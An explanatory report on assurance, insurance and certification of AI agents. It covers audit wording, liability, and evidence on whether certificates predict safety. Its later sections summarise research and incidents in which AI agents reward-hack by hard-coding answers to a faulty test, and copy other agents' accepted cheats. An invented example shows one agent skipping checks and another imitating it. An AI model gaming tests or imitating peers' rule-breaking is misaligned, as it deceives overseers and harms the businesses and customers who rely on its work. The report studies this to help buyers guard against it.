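An insurer can profitably cover an agent that it expects to fail, if the premium is high enough.

Example (invented):

| | Expected losses in a year | Premium | What the owner can advertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $10,000 | $14,000 | "Insured" |
| Agent B | $96,000 | $130,000 | "Insured" |

A buyer would learn more about the risk from the premium than from the existence of a policy. The policy's terms matter too, because they may exclude the failures that worry the buyer. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes AI policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the retailer switched from version 4.1 to 4.2 without telling its insurer, it could lose its cover and its certificate at the same time. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the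 policyholder can't explain, and an insurer might argue that any agent built on a language model is one.

A company can't assume its ordinary business insurance fills these gaps. According to Bloomberg Law, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states by mid-2026.

Some new policies better match the refund agent's risks. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell one to small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell designed it for losses when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. It may cover misdirected transactions and runaway charges for AI use. The policy would help a retailer survive an agent's failure but would not make that failure less likely.

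### Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1. Bramwell reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

Both publications call the offering an "assurance certification", a term that covers two different documents.

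| | SOC 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | An accountant's opinion | A scheme's decision |
| Who issues it | An accounting firm | AIUC |
| Who writes the criteria | The AICPA | AIUC |
| Main evidence | The accountant's examination of the company's controls | An auditor's review of code, settings and logs, plus AIUC's technical tests |
| Possible finding about the refund agent (invented) | Only two authorised employees could change the refund limit | The agent met the requirement on transaction limits |

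The accountant's opinion covers AIUC's tests only if its subject includes them, though a buyer who sees the two together might assume that it does. It isn't enough that an accounting firm took part in the AIUC-1 audit, since the firm could have collected evidence for AIUC's decision without giving an opinion of its own.

The AICPA is also revising its criteria for SOC 2. Its working group published a draft of new trust services criteria, which accountants use to judge controls, and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November, the AICPA proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

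The rules for the accountants' work may change more slowly. AICPA (2026) announced in February that it would seek comments on new attestation standards, partly because clients increasingly want assurance on matters beyond financial statements. The proposal would replace the current sections on examinations and reviews. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards* gives a proposed start date of 15 June 2029 for new engagements, but firms could adopt the standards earlier. Two reports from the same month could therefore follow different rules, so each should name the versions it used. METR's report, for example, cites the 2017 trust services criteria with guidance revised in 2022.

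### What companies claim about their certificates

Public announcements often claim more than the evidence supports. Fieldguide (2026) announced that AIUC-1 certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding work for accounting firms. The announcement describes thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. Good results would be evidence that the agents resist attacks of those kinds, but would not show that they operate safely at every accounting firm, since data, settings and staff differ.

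Fieldguide's technology chief, Chris Szymansky, went further and said that AIUC-1 certifies how the agents behave on real engagement data. A scenario based on a real incident is still a test, and the announcement gives no results from customers' engagements. The announcement also says that Schellman conducted the certification, so a reader could wrongly credit that firm with tests that AIUC ran.

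Krew, which sells AI voice agents for debt collection and other financial services, combined two kinds of work in one claim. The assurance company LRQA did a limited-assurance review of Krew's governance, including its risk management and human oversight. Separately, the testing company Coval ran more than 5,000 simulations of the voice agent. Krew's co-founder Michael Goh then called Krew the first provider in its industry to have its "AI voice agents externally audited".

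LRQA reviewed how Krew manages its AI, and Coval tested how the agent behaved. Neither the review nor the testing produced a professional opinion on the agent's behaviour, though a buyer might expect one from the word "audited". LRQA's announcement also says it "confirmed" that the governance framework meets best-practice principles. This sounds stronger than the usual conclusion of a limited-assurance review, which is that the reviewer found nothing to suggest otherwise.

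Coval reported a 100% pass rate on the measures most important for legal compliance, and error rates in the low single digits of basis points. A basis point is 0.01%, so two basis points in 5,000 simulations would be one error, if Coval counted one result per simulation. If the simulations were independent and resembled real calls, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 9.5 basis points for one error and 6 for none. These are good results, but an agent making 100,000 calls a month could make as many as 95 errors a month at the higher rate.

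KPMG (2026) made a narrower claim about its own AIUC-1 certificate. It named one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews staff about their expertise, and said that the certificate provides independent validation of its security, reliability and governance controls. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that more than 900 tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Tahirkheli called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it doesn't eliminate risks. Other companies could use this wording as a model.

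"Validated" is an especially unhelpful word because its meaning varies between sources. Hsu and colleagues use "Validated Profile" to mean that the firm tested its own agent. KPMG uses "validation" for a certificate from an outside scheme. The Paypers' *Kaufman Rossin validates Bretton AI agents* uses it for an accounting firm's review of agents that check bank customers. The review included the agents' accuracy, stability, change management and monitoring. It resembles the checks that banks commission on their risk models, and an accounting firm can do this work without issuing an attestation opinion.

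The claims could be more precise without becoming much longer.

| Company | What it claimed | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldguide | Certification validates that its agents operate safely | AIUC certified Field Agents against AIUC-1, after its own tests and an audit by Schellman |
| Krew | An external audit of its voice agents | LRQA gave limited assurance on Krew's governance, and Coval tested the voice agent in simulations |
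| KPMG | Independent validation of controls for aIQ Capture | Much the same, with "certification under AIUC-1" in place of "validation" |
| Bretton | Independent validation of its agents | Kaufman Rossin reviewed the agents' methods, outputs and governance |

A logo can mislead people even when the company words its claims carefully. The AICPA lets companies display the SOC logo for 12 months from the date of a report, according to a notice in Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025). That report covers April to 1 October 2025 and is dated 10 December 2025, so the company could display the logo until December 2026, more than 14 months after the last day the auditor examined. A scheme for agents should require the logo to link to the dates and scope of the assessment.

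### When outsiders can sue the assessor

The retailer has a contract with its assessor and can sue for careless work, though the contract often limits how much it can recover. Other people have no contract, so they need a legal rule that makes the assessor responsible to them. English and American courts often ask whether the assessor knew that particular people would rely on the report for a particular purpose. If the assessor addressed its report to the retailer's insurer, the insurer would have a stronger claim than a brand that saw only a badge on the website. This helps explain why METR's auditor listed the intended readers.

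The best-known European cases concern breast implants made by the French manufacturer PIP, which filled many of them with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system, which EU law required before PIP could sell the implants. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and PIP concealed the fraud from them. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that the inspectors would have discovered it by checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

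In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But once evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, a certifier had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that the purpose of the certifier's role was to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim damages from one.

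National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, the Court of Cassation overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favour in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. EU medical device rules now require certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

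These rulings don't directly apply to the refund agent, because no law requires its assessment. A customer whose address the agent disclosed would probably find it harder to sue the assessor than a patient would. A sensible assessor would still follow the Court of Justice's point about warning signs. If the assessor noticed that five refunds were missing from the agent's log and signed without investigating, a court would have more reason to find the work careless.

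### Legal protection for certified systems

Some lawmakers want to protect companies that follow a recognised standard. Texas offers limited protection in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing, or if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as NIST's. A certificate might help to prove that the company follows the framework, but it isn't a defence by itself. The defence applies only to the state attorney general's actions under the Act, so it wouldn't protect the retailer if a brand sued over stolen refunds.

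California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems. An early version would have given developers some protection against claims for injury or property damage if one of these bodies had certified the system.

The main argument for this protection is that it rewards companies for getting certified even if their customers don't ask for it. A careful company could also predict its legal costs better, which matters most to small companies that couldn't survive a long lawsuit.

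Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports opponents' argument that the threat of liability makes developers manage risk well. Protection from liability also leaves the loss with the injured party. If the retailer's certificate blocked their claims, the brands would lose their $20,000 even though they hadn't chosen the agent, the assessor or the standard. Protection would also make a certificate more valuable, which would give companies a stronger reason to look for a lenient assessor.

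The case against full immunity is stronger while schemes let companies choose their own assessors. A better rule would let a court consider the certificate as evidence of care, but only for the risks it covers and only if the deployment still matched the certificate's scope statement when the loss occurred.

### A certificate for the refund agent

The certificate below assumes that the agent passed all its floors. It keeps the assessor's opinion separate from the scheme's decision.

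Example (invented):

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Subject | The retailer's refund agent on its live US website, with model M 4.1 and the configuration of 1 October 2026 |
| Opinion | In our opinion, from 1 to 31 October 2026, every refund went to the original card, no order received more than $200, and at least 99.5% of decisions followed refund policy version 6 |
| Work done | We obtained reasonable assurance. We checked all refunds against the payment processor's records. We also checked 2,000 random decisions and found four mistakes. Two testers spent ten days trying to break the payment limits and failed |
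| Not covered | Organised fraud across accounts, stolen employee credentials, the model provider's security, advice on other subjects |
| Responsibilities | The retailer runs the agent, wrote the refund policy and paid us. We are responsible for this opinion |
| Limitations | Controls can fail and new attacks can succeed. This opinion is not a guarantee or insurance |
| Signed | The assessor, 1 November 2026 |
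| Scheme's decision | Certified until 31 October 2027, unless the public register shows otherwise |

The sample supports the accuracy claim, because with four mistakes in 2,000 decisions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.46%, just below the permitted 0.5%. The claims about the card and the $200 limit don't include "in all material respects", because a single exception would disprove either.

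The assessor should avoid several common phrases.

| Phrase to avoid | What is wrong with it | What the certificate uses |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe to deploy" | It gives no criteria and depends on where the buyer deploys the agent | Two payment limits and an accuracy standard |
| "Ensures that customers receive correct refunds" | It is a promise about the future | "In our opinion, from 1 to 31 October 2026" |
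| "Independently validated" | It could mean an audit, a test or a certificate, and hides who paid | The work done, and "paid us" |
| "Rigorously tested" | A reader can't tell how much testing took place | 2,000 decisions, and two testers for ten days |
| "No critical issues" | It leaves out lesser faults and the definition of "critical" | "Found four mistakes" |
| "The retailer's AI is certified" | It could refer to any of the retailer's agents | The agent, website, model and configuration |

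The retailer will still want something shorter for its website. It could write "Certified for refunds of up to $200 per order on our US site, based on an October 2026 assessment", with a link to the full certificate.

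## Relying on a rating: what it predicts and what it leaves out

Anyone relying on a certificate, however carefully worded, still has to decide whether to trust the agent. They need to find out whether the certificate covers their planned use and how much a pass lowers the risk.

### Six steps before relying on a certificate

Example (invented):

A lamp maker sells through the retailer's site and pays for refunds on its lamps. In February 2027 the retailer asks whether its certified agent can handle those refunds.

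| Step | What the lamp maker finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Match the scope to the planned use | The certificate covers US orders, but one lamp order in ten is Canadian | Asks for employees to keep handling Canadian orders |
| Check dates and changes | The assessor examined October 2026, and the register shows a new model version in January | Asks which tests the assessor repeated |
| Read exceptions and exclusions | Four of 2,000 decisions were wrong, and the certificate excludes organised fraud | Asks what went wrong, and how the retailer looks for fraud |
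| Ask for the latest retest | The new model made no mistakes in 300 refund decisions | Notes that up to 1% could still be wrong |
| Add its own controls | Nothing separately limits refunds on its lamps | Has the retailer cap them at $2,000 a day |
| Decide what would stop the deployment | Nobody has agreed on this | Agrees that employees take over if the scheme suspends the certificate, or if three of 100 sampled refunds are wrong |

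The first step is impossible if the certificate's scope is vague. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that a certificate whose scope is just "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer uses. Zeltser also suggests checking whether the vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages AI.

The lamp maker should agree on the stopping rule before the agent starts work, when nobody has a reason to defend the agent. Three mistakes in 100 is a reasonable threshold. An agent that met the certificate's 99.5% standard would make three or more only about 1.4% of the time, so the rule would rarely stop a good agent.

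The assessor can't decide for the lamp maker whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to the Financial Stability Board, leaves that final decision to the institution that uses the agent. AIUC's suggested outcomes include conditional approval and restriction. The lamp maker's cap and its exclusion of Canadian orders amount to a conditional approval.

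### How much a pass lowers the risk

A pass is evidence that an agent is sound only to the extent that flawed agents fail. Suppose 20% of the agents applying for a rating have a serious flaw. A careful audit passes 90% of sound agents and 30% of flawed ones, while a lenient audit passes 98% and 80%.

Example (invented):

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Careful audit | Lenient audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound agents that pass (of 800) | 720 | 784 |
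| Flawed agents that pass (of 200) | 60 | 160 |
| All agents that pass | 780 | 944 |
| Chance that an agent with a pass is flawed | 60/780, or about 8% | 160/944, or about 17% |

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(flaw | pass) = P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(pass)

Passing the careful audit lowers the risk that an agent is flawed from 20% to about 8%. Passing the lenient one hardly changes the risk, although the two certificates might look identical. Failing the lenient audit would be more informative than passing it, because 40 of the 56 agents that fail are flawed.

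A pass lowers the risk of a flaw only if sound agents pass more often than flawed ones. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives this condition for websites that display trust seals. If 20% of agents were flawed and both kinds passed 90% of the time, an agent that passed would still have a 20% chance of being flawed.

The chance that a certified agent is flawed also depends on which vendors apply. If the certificate attracted weak vendors and 40% of the agents submitted were flawed, an agent that passed the careful audit would still have an 18% chance of being flawed. If only 5% were flawed, the chance would be about 4% even with the lenient audit. Certified agents could therefore have a good record because the audit works or because good companies apply, and a simple comparison with uncertified agents can't show which.

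### Trust seals on bad websites

Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were, on average, less trustworthy than sites without one. TRUSTe sold the seal to companies such as Microsoft and eBay, which displayed it on their sites. Edelman checked about half a million popular websites against results from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up for emails, installed downloads and recorded any spam or spyware.

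| Websites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for popularity or compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

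This is partly because TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and complaints but did not limit how many emails a site could send. One certified site generated 485 emails a week to a single test address. Enforcement was also weak. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that all the others had to make changes before certification. Neither figure shows whether the worst sites were the ones that failed.

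BBBOnLine's competing privacy seal involved more checks, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. Edelman considers this a modest success, but with only three such sites, the advantage was not statistically significant. Among the more complex sites, the estimate showed a disadvantage.

TRUSTe's membership also got worse. Later tests found none of its 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members from January 2006. Edelman argues that good early members gave the seal a reputation, which worse companies could then exploit because users were slow to notice. He had to assume that sites hadn't changed their behaviour since joining, and he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The pattern still matters to buyers of certified agents, because AIUC-1 is new and its later members may not resemble its first ones.

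### Certificates and later incidents

Other schemes have better records. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that covers five basic kinds of security control, such as firewalls and software updates. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data from 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister put the reduction at 92%.

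Comparing certified and uncertified holders of the same policy is better than comparing certified organisations with everyone else, but the two groups of policyholders can still differ in how careful they are. Certified organisations were unusual: only about 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held the certificate, according to The Record. Most of them also told DSIT's researchers that they would probably have adopted the controls anyway. If they were right, the certificate mostly identified organisations that were already careful. An insurer could still use it to set premiums, but a government that required every organisation to get certified might see a much smaller drop in claims than the comparison suggests.

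*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) separates the two explanations more convincingly. It examined American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a health and safety management standard. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. The researchers then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. They estimate that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. This is encouraging for certificates that cover a company's processes, though a factory changes more slowly than an AI agent.

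In cyber security, simple comparisons between firms can make good controls look harmful, because firms often buy protection after an attack and attractive targets buy more of it. Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied 993 Israeli firms in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* and found that those with more precautions had more incidents.

To get around this problem, the researchers used a 2017 government directive. They assumed that firms that fully implemented it had adopted more precautions before the period in which they reported incidents. They estimated that adopting six basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication, cut the riskiest firms' chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. "Incident" here includes attempted attacks that staff had to handle. The estimate also assumes that the directive affected incidents only through the precautions.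 If the firms that followed it were also more careful in other ways, the true effect is smaller. The study measured precautions, so a certificate would predict fewer incidents only if its holders really had them.

The evidence is weaker for the certificates that AI vendors most often show buyers. A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, summarised by the Norwegian university NTNU, predicted that ISO/IEC 27001 certification would improve technical security at small operators. The result was inconclusive for medium-sized operators and negative for large ones. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* found that about 29% of S&P 500 companies have SOC audits, mainly because they handle data for corporate customers. That finding doesn't show whether those customers suffer fewer breaches.

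Westland (2018) studied attestations about internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American reform of company reporting. An unfavourable attestation under section 404 of the Act predicted about 8.5% more breaches. For a company with a 4% chance of a breach, that would mean about 4.3%, so even the most informative attestation in the study predicted breaches only weakly.

There seem to be no public data on whether certified AI agents have fewer incidents or insurance claims than uncertified ones. Such data will take time to collect because serious incidents are rare.

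Example (invented):

Each year, 4% of uncertified agents have a serious incident, and certification halves the rate to 2%. A researcher would need to follow about 1,140 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

Comparing incidents at certified and uncertified companies would mix the effect of certification with differences between the companies that seek it and those that don't. A scheme with a waiting list could avoid this by choosing at random which applicants to assess first, then comparing their incidents with those of the companies still waiting. Until someone does this, buyers have no measured figure for how much a certificate reduces losses.

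### Risks beyond one deployment

Some risks would remain even if a certificate predicted the agent's own mistakes perfectly, and the most damaging may be a fault that many agents share.

Example (invented):

An insurer covers refund agents at 200 retailers. Each agent has a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs $50,000.

| | If the faults are unrelated | If all the agents use one model and the fault is in it |
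|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $100,000 a year | $100,000 a year |
| Chance that ten or more agents fail in a year | About 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss if the shared fault occurs | Does not apply | $10 million |

The insurer could go bankrupt even if all 200 certificates were accurate. The shared platforms that Hsu and colleagues describe carry the same risk. Using different models would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance.

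AIUC suggests that financial institutions and authorities monitor how many firms or business lines depend on the same model, platform or data source. An insurer could similarly record the model behind each policy and limit its total exposure to any one model. The retailer can't monitor this shared dependence by itself because it doesn't know which models other companies use.

The rating also leaves out misuse by authorised users. Suppose a support employee asks the refund agent for the address of a former partner who is a customer. The employee has permission to see orders, so the agent gives the correct address. Every control in the certificate could work as designed and still allow this, because the assessor only checked whether strangers could get the address. The retailer would need to look for unusual searches by its own staff and require a reason for opening an order.

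The certificate also can't cover attacks that nobody had invented when the assessor tested the agent, though the lamp maker's daily cap would limit the loss from them.

Other harm can occur before a company deploys a model, while the developer is still training or testing it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents whose unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. One OpenAI agent used exploits that other agents had suggested. The foundation cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they influenced one another. An assessor who examined the finished refund agent would learn nothing about such an incident, which only an audit of the developer could cover.

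### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of influence directly in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by stopping to report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, which the instructions forbade.

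Some agents worked alone. Others could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". These results are from experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
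| A teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |

The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. Vaid's main explanation is that the agents treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat but added that an audit had reversed the decision, the share that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. The cheat also showed the agents a method that worked, which may be why many copied it even after a rejection.

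The habit of cheating could carry over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, when the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those with none. Warnings from the honest agents held the final share to 12%. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated, so the spread wasn't inevitable.

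Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so a buyer shouldn't assume that one supplier's models are immune. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages may be very different for agents handling refunds.

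Even so, the study shows a serious weakness in certifying agents one at a time. An assessor who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time, but in a team it could cheat almost every time.

Example (invented):

The refund agent reads similar past cases before it decides a claim. The retailer adds a second agent, which saves time by approving claims for broken lamps without checking the photos. The support system marks these cases "resolved". The refund agent then reads them and stops checking photos too.

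Each agent could have passed its own assessment. The assessor would find the problem only by testing the refund agent with realistic past cases, including some where another agent broke the rules and the system accepted the result. The scope statement should therefore record whether the agent can read other agents' work, even if it can't send them requests. A new agent that writes to the same records should count as a material change.

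The retailer can also reduce the risk. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings arrive before acceptance. The retailer could, for example, mark a refund "resolved" only after separate software confirms that the agent opened the photo. Removing rejected cheats from the record would be an easy precaution, though Vaid did not test whether it would stop the spread.

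### When a certificate replaces a buyer's own checks

A label can make buyers less careful. DSIT found that 48% of organisations that use Cyber Essentials save time on security checks when a potential supplier is certified. The share was 59% for Cyber Essentials Plus, which includes independent testing. Saving time is one of the purposes of certification, but the scheme doesn't address advanced, targeted attacks, so a buyer that skipped all its checks would be unprotected against them. TRUSTe's case was worse, because members displayed its seal to win users' trust while its terms prohibited users from relying on it.

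On the other hand, many organisations would check very little without a certification scheme. Among those that had never held Cyber Essentials, 72% used no other security scheme or standard, yet they were about as confident in their security as certified organisations. Certification doesn't seem to make organisations complacent. Certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that had never been certified, and 76% had taken precautions beyond those the scheme requires. Worried organisations may be more likely to apply, so this doesn't prove that the scheme made them more careful.

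Whether a certificate helps depends on how strict it is and what it replaces. The earlier figures can show this if we assume the buyer also has its own check that catches half of the flawed agents and never rejects a sound one.

Example (invented):

| What the buyer relies on | Chance that an agent it accepts is flawed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| A lenient certificate | 17% |
| Its own check | 11% |
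| A lenient certificate and its own check | 9% |
| A careful certificate | 8% |
| A careful certificate and its own check | 4% |

A buyer that replaces its own check with a careful certificate is slightly better off, but one that relies on a lenient certificate instead raises its risk of ending up with a flawed agent from 11% to 17%. Even the lenient certificate helps a little if the buyer would otherwise have checked nothing. But if more than about a third of buyers had been doing their own checks, and all of them stopped when the lenient certificate appeared, buyers as a whole would end up with more flawed agents than before.

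The combined figures assume that the buyer's check and the audit miss different flaws. The lamp maker should therefore not repeat the assessor's tests of the $200 limit. It should use the time to look for groups of accounts that claim refunds on the same lamp, because the certificate does not cover organised fraud.
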